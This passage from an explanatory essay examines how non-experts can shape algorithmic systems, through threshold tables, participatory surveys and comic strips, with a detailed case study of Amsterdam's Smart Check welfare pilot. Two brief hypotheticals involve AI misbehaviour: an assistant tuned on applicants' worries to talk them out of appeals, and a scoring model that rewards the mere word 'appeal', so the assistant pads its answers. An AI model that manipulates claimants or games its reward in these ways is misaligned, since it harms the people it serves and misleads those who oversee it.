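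A quick check of spending would not have revealed this, because Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they also had more active illnesses, 1.9 compared with 1.2, and the extra spending was too small to match the extra illness.

This is a serious problem for a strict division between aims and means. Doctors, patients and insurers could have agreed to help the sickest and left the developers to choose what the model should predict. Cost seemed a convenient stand-in for sickness, but using it meant that patients who had trouble getting care in the past were less likely to get help in future, and nobody had been asked to approve that.

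The fault takes one sentence and no mathematics to explain, and a patient who had put off seeing a doctor for a year could easily have said why a small bill doesn't mean good health. Specialists discovered the fault, however, using the model's scores and medical records, which outsiders rarely get. A defender of the division could also say that the developers simply did their job badly and that better experts would have chosen a better measure.

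The invented city's model has the same weakness, since it learned to predict what inspectors had found, not which claims were too high. A panel that only chose aims would never hear about this. It would have to ask exactly what the model predicts and how that differs from what the city cares about. It would also have to keep asking, because engineers don't always notice when a technical choice is also a choice about values.

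So the engineer is right that people who want to steer the design need to know the effects of some technical choices, but that doesn't mean they have to read the formalism to learn them.

### A threshold described by its consequences

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, of whom 100 are true cases, meaning the people it is supposed to find. An engineer offers the panel two thresholds. At the lower one, the model has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of true cases it finds) and a precision of 40% (the share of flagged people who are true cases). At the higher one, sensitivity is 45% and precision is 75%. Most panel members would probably have little to say about that. The engineer could present the same choice like this:

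| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 80 | 45 |
| True cases missed | 20 | 55 |
| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 15 |

The lower threshold finds 35 more true cases but wrongly flags 105 more people, or three for each additional case found. It therefore does less total harm if a missed case is more than three times as harmful as a wrong flag. The panel can discuss this without algebra by asking whether missing one case is worse than wrongly flagging three people.

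Whether three wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens to people after the model has scored them. If the true cases are families about to lose their homes and a flag brings a phone call from a debt adviser, three unnecessary calls do little harm. If the true cases are overpayments of 40 euros a month and a flag freezes a family's benefits for six weeks, the same number of wrong flags does terrible harm. A claimant who has lived through a six-week freeze knows more than the engineer about how bad a wrong flag is.

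The panel can compare the boxes of the table without reading the formalism or the data that determine how many people are in each. Shen and colleagues' participants had trouble with comparisons even when the labels were plain, so the engineer should work out the three-to-one figure in advance.

The table can still mislead the panel. It relies on someone knowing who the 100 true cases are. A table based on the city's labels would count every unchecked overpaid claim as correct. The totals also don't show whom the errors affect. A hundred of the 120 people wrongly flagged could live in Northside, and the panel would find out only if it asked for a separate table for each district.

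The panel also sees only the columns somebody chose to calculate. A model that doesn't use house moves might miss 25 cases and wrongly flag 90 people. Many panel members might prefer that model to either option they were shown, but they can't vote for it if no engineer has built it.

### A survey with 16,352 possible models

A threshold is probably the easiest technical choice to explain in terms of its consequences. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) were much more ambitious and asked members of the public to make eight decisions about a model's design and evaluation. The model was meant to predict whether low-income Americans had public health insurance, so that local governments could find people who needed help getting it. The data were real, but no government planned to use the model.

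The researchers recruited most participants through a website that offers music games. Visitors first guessed which of ten short pieces of music were generated by AI, and then the researchers asked them to help with the insurance model. A short introduction to each decision gave arguments for and against the options. Participants could also reply that they didn't understand, that they preferred not to answer, or that they had a better idea. In 20 days, 517 people answered at least part of the section on the insurance model.

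| Decision | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the data | 511 combinations |
| Whether the model may use race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Whether and how to sort incomes into bands | 4 |
| Whether to use a simple or a complex model | 2 |
| Which kind of error to concentrate on when judging the model | 2 |
| Whether to compare every group or only the largest with all the others | 2 |
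| Whom to test the model on | 6 |
| Whether to include groups in the tests that the data left out | 2 |

The first four decisions define the model and allow 16,352 combinations (511 × 4 × 4 × 2). The other four concern testing and allow 48 combinations. The researchers built every possible model and tested each in all 48 ways, so they could compare the public's choices with all the alternatives.

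For each decision, no more than 10% of participants said they didn't understand it. About half chose to keep all nine groups. The most popular model kept every group, used both race and sex, left incomes unchanged, and was of the complex type. It was close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so few other models did better on one without doing worse on the other. Fairness here meant that the model performed similarly well across racial groups.

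The participants also avoided some bad habits of specialists. Simson and colleagues cite an earlier review of 59 fairness studies that used the COMPAS data. In 38 of them, researchers dropped some racial groups, and in 53 they reduced race to two categories by dropping or merging groups. The public's favourite way of testing the insurance model kept all the groups and compared each with every other.

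This study is the most direct evidence against the claim that non-experts can't contribute to technical choices, but it has several large gaps. Specialists chose which decisions participants would make and wrote all the standard options. They had hoped to explain different types of model, but found this too much for a single study and reduced the choice to "simple" (a logistic regression) or "complex" (a random forest). Participants who ticked "complex" expressed a preference for flexibility over readability, which is useful to know but much less than choosing a model.

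The participants also weren't the people the insurance model would affect, so they had nothing to lose if it was bad. They had come to the website to play a game about music. Only 37% lived in the United States, about 62% were men, and the average age was 29.

The figure of under 10% is self-reported, as the study didn't test anyone's understanding. Saha and colleagues found that people who feel they understand a fairness rule often don't. Many participants also left questions blank or preferred not to answer, and some of them may have been confused.

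The success of the most popular model isn't strong evidence of understanding, because anyone who thought "leave nothing out and use the powerful one" would have chosen it without weighing any of the arguments. That rule of thumb is sensible and happened to work well here, but with the city's data it would keep the house moves in.

The vote on errors is also hard to interpret. Participants had to decide whether it was more important to find as many uninsured people as possible or to avoid listing insured people as uninsured. They split almost exactly in half. That could reflect real disagreement about what matters, but we would also expect a roughly even split if everyone had chosen at random. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly didn't favour either option significantly more than others did, which fits both explanations.

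The most worrying result was that the second most popular combination of groups to keep in the data, after all nine, was White people alone. Simson and colleagues suspect that the question's introduction may have influenced people, because it mentioned that developers sometimes leave out small groups to protect privacy or simplify the analysis. They also found that participants were more likely to include a group they belonged to. A different crowd of visitors might therefore have put the all-White data set first, and a council that had promised to follow the vote would have had to use that data set or break its promise.

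Simson and colleagues suggest letting the public rule out options they find unacceptable, so that developers choose among the rest. Whether this protects a minority depends on how many people must object to rule something out. If it takes 51% of participants, a small group can't on its own block a data set that leaves it out, but it can if each affected group has a veto.

The study is inconclusive about what non-experts understand, but it does show that asking hundreds of them about technical choices doesn't necessarily produce a poor model.

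### What participants get to decide in practice

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its outputs, but only 8 took their input on the type of model, the features, the objective or the thresholds.

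None of the 80 projects let stakeholders rule out AI altogether. But the researchers had searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would have missed a project in which a community talked a hospital out of using AI at the first meeting. Even so, people involved in several of the projects said they could often discuss only how to introduce AI, not whether to.

Project leaders chose the stakeholders in 74 of 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Three projects involved community stakeholders from beginning to end.

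The engineer could read these figures as confirmation that stakeholders have nothing to contribute to the model itself. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners from these projects, and some would have partly agreed. One said that people without AI expertise "do not know how to discuss these issues" unless somebody explains what the design choices lead to. But the interviewees also blamed short deadlines, a lack of money, managers' targets and, for academics, the pressure to publish. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Two hours would hardly be enough to discuss a points system, so we can learn little from these projects about what people could manage with more time.

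Elmqvist and colleagues describe five projects from Aarhus University in Denmark, which involved school teachers, designers and musicians, Wikipedia editors, farmers, and workers at the toy company LEGO. They conclude that stakeholders often helped define the problem and design the interface, but the researchers typically kept control of the model's structure, training and objective.

Workers at LEGO check the measurements of thousands of very similar parts. In workshops with them, researchers learned that many errors involved nearly symmetrical parts, which are easy to measure the wrong way round. The researchers showed the workers augmented-reality glasses that could point to the right spot, but the workers rejected them, and the researchers eventually built a display into the table. The workers had no say in which AI methods the researchers chose or how they trained the model. But the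 workshops still affected the training set, because the researchers used what they learned there to generate extra images of the nearly symmetrical parts in many positions.

The project in Danish high schools went furthest. Students labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and their class used the labels to train and test a language model. The project then combined labels from several classes to train better models, which it shared with those classes. Deciding whether a sentence by Andersen is cheerful or sad takes close reading and some knowledge of nineteenth-century Danish. On this subject, the students and their teachers could contribute more to the model than an engineer with no interest in literature.

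According to Elmqvist and colleagues, the teachers could take control of the tools only once they had a deeper understanding of the data practices behind them, which took months of workshops and joint lessons. In the Wikipedia project, five editors tried a tool that highlights sentences where a link to another article might belong. They formed a workable idea of what it did without knowing the algorithm in detail, which suggests that less understanding may be enough. However, all five had been involved with AI on Wikipedia before, so they weren't typical editors.

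Elmqvist and colleagues favour participation, and they chose projects they already knew in order to illustrate their approach. This makes it more telling that they found so little participation in the technical choices. Participants in these projects seem to have shared in labelling more easily than in choosing the objective, perhaps because labelling calls for knowledge they already had.

### Eight points where people could have a say

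A city that wanted to do better would need to know which decisions it could open up. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the development of a model step by step and identify points at which the people affected have a legitimate interest in the outcome. For the invented city, which might also want an assistant that answers applicants' questions, their list could lead to questions like these:

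| Point in development | A question for the city's panel |
|---|---|
| Permission to use AI | Should a model select claims for review at all? |
| Collecting data | May the city use records of house moves? |
| Labelling | Does a claim that nobody checked count as correct? |
| Type of model | Must applicants be able to work out their own score? |
| Objective and measures of success | How many needless reviews are acceptable for each overpayment found? |
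| Fine-tuning | What principles should the assistant follow when it answers applicants? |
| Evaluation and launch | Did the tests meet the limits that the panel set at the start? |
| Behaviour in use | Which sources may the assistant consult about deadlines? |

People can answer these questions without reading a model's parameters, though a panel would need someone to explain what depends on each. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the details of a model's structure are usually too technical for the public to decide directly. They argue that people can still have views about properties that depend on the structure, such as how explainable the model is or how much energy it uses. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to ignore those views. An engineer who doesn't want the panel's advice can say that its preferred model isn't feasible, and the panel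 would need an independent expert to check.

They are mainly interested in how to combine people's answers. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and suggest a method based on the median for choosing numerical limits. Suppose five panel members each write down how many wrong flags they would accept to find one more true case, and their answers are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 20. The lower threshold in the earlier example produces three wrong flags for each additional true case. The average answer is 5.6, so a council that used the average would choose the lower threshold, although three of the five members would accept at most two wrong flags. The median is 2, and would still be 2 if the member who wrote 20 had written 200, so a council that used the median would choose the higher threshold.

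Another of their standards is that people should never get a worse result because they took part. Some voting rules break this standard, and an AI system could too. For example, a company could ask applicants what worries them about the assistant, then use the answers to make the assistant better at talking them out of an appeal.

Bachmann and colleagues didn't test their theoretical proposal on anyone. They leave open how to find out what non-experts want when a decision is technically complex. This is a large gap, because even the best voting rule can't improve on answers that people gave without understanding the question. They see the black-box nature of AI as a separate problem from collective control, which also depends on, for example, whether a company releases its model's parameters.

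### When another company has already trained the model

If the city buys a large language model for its assistant, it can't put most of those questions to its panel in full, because the developer has already collected the data, chosen the structure and the objective, and done most of the fine-tuning. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points out that such models are built for a very wide range of uses, so any group that wants to influence one has to compete with a very large number of other affected groups for one firm's time and resources.

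Understanding the model would do little to help a group influence how a foundation model is trained. A claimant with a doctorate in machine learning has no more influence over the company's training data than one who left school at 16. Elmqvist and colleagues think no community process could realistically overcome the cost and scale of training a foundation model, and they concentrate on the systems that others build on top of one.

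*Participation in the age of foundation models* proposes a "subfloor" between the general model and the individual products, consisting of technical infrastructure, rules and governance shared by organisations in one field, such as journalism or financial services. Benefit offices in 50 cities, for instance, could jointly maintain a collection of test cases, a set of corrected letters for fine-tuning and a list of things an assistant must never tell an applicant, and claimants' organisations could sit on the board. The board would have fewer kinds of harm to consider than the company does. Its decisions could also apply in all 50 cities, which would make better use of the claimants' time than 50 separate workshops.

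Under this arrangement, the company would still control the underlying model. The board could fine-tune and test the model, but if the company replaced it with a new version, the board would have to repeat the tests and might find that its corrections no longer worked. If the company refused to help, the cities could switch to another supplier or go without a model. Only the last option requires no access to the company's data or parameters, and the council could let its panel vote on it before signing a contract.

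## Ways to take part without reading the model

A vote on whether to sign a contract lets the panel say only yes or no. If the council wants more than that, somebody has to turn what claimants say into something engineers can use, such as a label, a choice between two cases, a written principle or a test. People can supply all of these without reading the model's parameters. But whoever converts what they say makes choices that the participants may never hear about.

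### Go-betweens

In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) use the term "participation brokers" for people who decide who takes part and in what, then turn the results into inputs for a model. They interviewed 18 brokers, ten of them academics and the rest from industry, government or civil society.

Several brokers had to teach participants something before the data they collected from them could be useful. In one project, participants contributed examples of objects, and the broker explained why the model needed examples from different places and in different light. If people don't understand that, the broker said, "the data is rubbish". Participants had to learn one practical fact about training, but not how the model works.

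Labelling caused more friction. Some participants grew frustrated when the conversation narrowed from their problems to the data format a model needs. In the invented city, a claimant at a labelling session might want to explain that many overpayments start when an official misreads a payslip, but the broker has to record a 1 or a 0. Brokers also controlled the categories. The claimant could choose between "overpaid" and "correct", but could add "overpaid through the city's mistake" only if the broker agreed.

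Most brokers said that building the model was the hardest stage to open up to participants, and several preferred to involve people in judging the results. In some projects in the Global South, participants drew on their knowledge of the field to decide whether a model was good enough to use, a decision that doesn't require understanding the formalism.

The people a model makes predictions about were mostly absent. Brokers usually invited the intended users, such as medical professionals, and one said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms. The equivalent in a benefits office would be inviting caseworkers but not claimants.

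A broker can also hinder participation. A team member who worked on another project's algorithm told Delgado and colleagues that the human-computer interaction specialists talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". Cooper and Zafiroglu add that starting with a demonstration, as several brokers did to make the subject less abstract, may rule out the option of not using machine learning. They interviewed no participants, and they looked for projects with a good reputation, so ordinary projects may well do worse.

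### Design choices as a comic strip

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) adapts comicboarding, a method that uses comic strips to draw out people's ideas, to get specific feedback on an AI system used in homeless services. The adapted method splits the development of an AI system into design components, such as the definition of its task, so that people can respond to one choice at a time.

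A comic strip for the invented city might show a council officer with a pile of applications, then an engineer asking, "What should the computer look for?", followed by an empty speech bubble. One claimant might write "people who got too much because the form is confusing", and another "people who are owed money". Each has proposed a different target for the model without hearing the word "objective". Simson and colleagues' survey mostly asked people to pick from a list, whereas participants filling in an empty bubble can give an answer that no specialist had thought of.

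The claimant can't tell from the strip whether the city has the data to build such a model. The council can also collect everybody's bubbles and still build the original model. Whoever draws the first picture has a good deal of influence. A strip that begins with the officer's pile of paper implies that the city's problem is too many applications, but a claimant might have started with somebody waiting eight weeks for money.

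### Collecting the examples

Participants can shape a model more directly by making its training set. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes tools designed with activists who monitor gender-related violence. The models identify news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. To train them, the team took relevant articles from the activists' databases, then added irrelevant ones that were easy to confuse with them.

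The activists' knowledge enters the model through these examples. They may find it hard to write a formula that separates feminicide from other killings, but they have years of practice deciding which articles belong in the database. The partnership went further than most because it also covered annotation, modelling and evaluation.

It helped that the activists designed the model for their own use. If they label articles badly, their search results get worse, and they can stop using the model if they dislike it. Claimants who label benefit files, however, would be training a model used to inspect people like them, and some would reasonably refuse.

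### A model that votes for you

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had each stakeholder build a computational model that represented their views and voted on their behalf. The case study was a service that transports donated food, where the quickest delivery isn't always the fairest.

A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose a driver has one load of food and three pantries want it.

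| Pantry | Distance | Residents in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 km | 10% |
| Middle | 6 km | 30% |
| Far | 12 km | 42% |

A participant, Rosa, says she would choose Middle over Near, and Middle over Far. The software scores each pantry by subtracting w points per kilometre from the poverty percentage. Rosa's first answer means 30 − 6w is greater than 10 − 2w, so w must be below 5. Her second means 30 − 6w is greater than 42 − 12w, so w must be above 2.

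Any value of w between 2 and 5 fits what she said. With w at 3, the scores are 4 for Near, 12 for Middle and 6 for Far, so her second choice is Far. With w at 4, the scores are 2 for Near, 6 for Middle and −6 for Far, so her second choice is Near.

Suppose each model gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Two other participants care mainly about distance, and their models rank the pantries Near, Middle, Far. If Rosa's w is 3, Near and Middle tie with 4 points each. If it is 4, Near wins by 5 to 4. Rosa wanted the food to go to Middle, but she never saw the number that determines whether Middle can still win. One more question comparing Near and Far would have settled her ranking here. With ten features instead of two, she would have to answer many more.

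The Institute for the Future of Work's summary of *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness. As the experiments on understanding showed, such confidence is weak evidence that a model is accurate. The organisers can test Rosa's model better by giving her 20 new cases and counting how often it makes the same choice as she does.

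Her views may also change as she answers. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, found that many people's priorities were very different by the end. Somebody might start out wanting resources close to home, then wonder during the comparisons whether poverty and income should count as well. Such changes are reasonable, since people are supposed to learn from thinking about hard cases. But a model fitted to all of Rosa's answers would mix her earlier views with her current ones.

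Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object to relying on preferences at all when the stakes are high. Their example is San Francisco, where families rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places. They call a ranked list a coarse, subjective and incomplete account of what a family values and needs. A family can put the least bad school first but can't use the list to ask for a better one. Similarly, Rosa can choose between pantries but can't suggest that the charity run a second van.

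They don't dismiss preferences in every setting. They propose that families could also help decide the order of priority rules, such as whether siblings come before neighbours, or give weights to the features of schools. Before families weight features, the community would have to discuss which ones to offer. They warn that without this discussion, a process that looks democratic can still produce autocratic decisions that are difficult to change when something goes wrong.

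### From a sentence to a training signal

Written principles seem to avoid this problem, because people can ask for anything in ordinary language. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what principles their models should follow. Suppose the invented city's panel writes this principle for the assistant that answers applicants' questions: "Tell people about their right to appeal, even if they don't ask."

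Everyone on the panel can read that sentence, but training needs numbers. One common way to get them has four steps:

1. Engineers collect thousands of questions that applicants might ask and have the assistant write two answers to each.
2. They show another language model, the judge, the panel's sentence and both answers, and ask which answer follows the sentence better.
3. They train a scoring model on the judge's verdicts. It gives each answer a number, and the formula from the benefit model turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the probability is 69%.
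4. They adjust the assistant's parameters so that its answers get higher scores.

The panel's words appear only in the second step, where a model interprets them. If the judge rewards every mention of appeals, the scoring model may learn to give points for the word "appeal". The assistant could then add a paragraph about appeals when someone asks for the office's opening hours. If the engineers collected only questions about rejected claims, the assistant might not mention appeals to somebody whose payment is late. If the panel has also asked for short answers, the process needs some way to decide which principle takes priority.

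Non-experts can read the rule, but its effect depends on the questions, the judge, the scoring model and the final round of training. The last two steps again involve parameters that they can't read. Training can also have effects that no written principle addresses, as it did in the models trained on insecure code.

A panel can still check much of this by looking at what goes into the process and what comes out, without having to understand what happens in between. Each comparison is a question and two answers in plain language, so members could decide 100 of them and see how often the judge agreed. If it disagreed on ten, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 5% and 18%, and the panel could use the ten cases to see where its sentence was unclear. Members could then put their own questions to the finished assistant.

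### Testing and contesting the outputs

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue that transparency and explanations are too weak as goals, and that designers should aim for contestability, which Walmsley also proposes. A contestable system lets people question it while they use it and changes in response, whereas appeals usually happen outside a system, after it has produced a result.

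Three design principles come from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a machine-learning system for psychotherapy. First, developers should introduce the system in phases, with expert users who can give feedback. Second, users should be able to trace a prediction back to its sources. Third, users should be able to record disagreements, and developers should watch for overall effects that could harm vulnerable people.

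This would have helped the applicant whose street got a new number. A caseworker who knows the street could mark the claim "not a move" and give the reason. After 40 such notes from the same street, the city would know that its register was wrong and that the households had not moved. The caseworker needs to know the neighbourhood, but not how much weight the model gives to house moves. Recording a reason also eases Bratteteig and Verne's worry about systems that learn from use, because the caseworker is teaching the model on purpose.

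The chapter is mainly about professionals, and its main example is software that lawyers use to sort documents. Its argument is harder to apply to claimants, who get a letter and can't log in to the system. A claimant can dispute the facts of one case but can't see that Northside gets five times as many inspections as Southside. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan hope that contestable systems will also engage the people subject to decisions. They call contestable design a research agenda, not a set of settled techniques.

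A right to object may not make people accept a system either. In a study of benefit recipients described by the Max Planck Society, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change participants' basic rejection of it.

Some tools let groups test a model before it makes decisions about anyone. *A design approach towards participatory machine learning* describes a prototype that Noothout and van Kemenade built in nine days with Kars Alfrink, a researcher at TU Delft. It concerns an imagined system in which Amsterdam's parking-control cars also look for rubbish on the streets. People gather around a tablet and move a slider that sets how confident the model must be before it reports something. They see the effect on the workload of city staff, on three neighbourhoods and on individual photographs.

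This is an interactive version of the threshold table from the invented city, and the maps would show a gap between districts that the totals hide. Participants still can't change the model, the training photographs or the decision to send out the cars. Alfrink was using the prototype in a field study when the article appeared, so the article reports no results.

### What Amsterdam explained and what the clients' council answered

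Amsterdam's real system, Smart Check, resembles the invented city's but had a much harder test. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

The city began designing the system in 2019. Caseworkers were already selecting suspicious applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much must repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

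The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model from the same family as the one Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and people who spoke for them. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the team gave the council an in-depth presentation at the end of 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, its data and parameters, its effect on how staff worked, and the bias analysis. Members asked questions, then took time to deliberate. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one of them, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters.

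In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, that variables such as year of birth built bias into the algorithm, and that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city cut the number of variables and removed age, but it rejected the main advice and continued the experiment.

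In the first full test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made meaningful errors and more weight to those with a Western nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

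Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal error rates for two groups could hide differences within them. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of Dutch men and 10% of Dutch women, but 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women. If there are as many migrant men as migrant women, the overall rate is 10% for both Dutch people and migrants, yet migrant women are three times as likely as migrant men to face a needless investigation.

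In the pilot, from April to July 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications that staff also reviewed. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Bias had also returned, but in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

The journalists found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a disparity the city had not checked for. Privacy law barred the city from sharing the real scores, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. Other cities could offer claimants' organisations the same arrangement.

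The project team wanted another 12 months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not yet corrected.

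### What the council needed to understand

Council members could make their objections without reading the model. They needed to know that it used year of birth, that few applications were fraudulent, and what happens to people after they are flagged. Lighthouse Reports notes that investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Some members knew the welfare system from the inside, and they learned the rest from the city's presentation.

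The council could have used more technical help in places. The 3% figure refers to fraud, but the model looked for major errors of any kind, and a fair share of investigations found something. An independent adviser might have suggested comparing the needless investigations under the model with those under the caseworkers. The city could have made that comparison only by running tests, and it ran the first ones two months after the council's letter.

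The outcome also does not prove that the council understood the model better than its builders. The council had predicted bias in general, which was a fairly safe prediction, and nobody seems to have foreseen that the bias would change direction. The engineers were surprised even though their model was readable. Van der Vliet had spent decades working with women on welfare and might well have asked whether the tests covered applicants with children, if the council had still been talking to the city by then.

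Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. The group had reason to be emotional, because a national scandal had come to light a few years earlier. The government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. People who remember that can reasonably want stronger evidence than a successful bias test. They can also object to profiling even if it is accurate, and better engineering would not resolve that objection.

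Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs: being informed, giving consent and having agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. They argue that each rung requires the ones below it. They consider people informed when they know and understand enough to decide whether to take part. By that standard the council was informed. It refused consent, and the city went ahead anyway. Better explanations wouldn't have changed that, because the council had no power to stop the project.

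Elected politicians were hardly better able to take part. City council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month before the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

### Participation that lends legitimacy

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a project look acceptable without changing it. They observe that when cities require workshops before granting building permits, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people ask for.

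Sloane and colleagues also point out that people often take part in machine learning without being asked. Internet users label pictures when they prove they aren't robots, and drivers supply traffic data for maps. The researchers call this "participation as work" and want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay people. The Amsterdammers who were the subjects of the 3,400 old investigations contributed to Smart Check in much the same way, and probably few of them would have volunteered.

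They contrast this with participation as consultation, which is short and occasional, and participation as justice, which means long partnerships based on trust and mutual benefit. They doubt that such partnerships are possible for many commercial products, because they take time and money in each new place, and companies want systems that spread cheaply. They propose a searchable database of failed projects, including failures of participation, so that designers can learn from them.

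openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* present Amsterdam's Smart Check project as an example for civil servants. They credit the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" and add that the algorithm "was eventually discontinued". About 20 months before the city discontinued it, the council had advised the city to do so, but readers have to find the separate project page to learn this.

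The usual reply is that limited participation is better than none, and Amsterdam partly supports this. Without the council, the model might have kept age and used more variables. The council's letter also put a clear refusal on the public record, where journalists and politicians could find it. Sloane and colleagues themselves accept short consultations when nothing more is feasible, as long as the organisers design them for the setting and hear from the right people.

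The reply is weaker when the organisers don't say in advance what is open to change. Claimants then spend evenings on a decision that somebody has already made, and the organisers can still list them among the people they consulted. Under Amsterdam's own participation rules, officials should be clear from the start about the scope of participation and what they will do with people's input. If the council had known it could change the variables but not stop the project, it might have declined to take part, or stayed long enough to ask about children.

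The Participation Council no longer exists. The municipality of Amsterdam withdrew the ordinance behind it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of a connection.

A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor council with six to twelve members. It gets more support, including staff who explain policy questions and help it write its advice. It normally has six weeks to respond to a request, and members of the old council can't join. If it advised against another Smart Check, the city's executive would have to consider that advice explicitly but could still go ahead.
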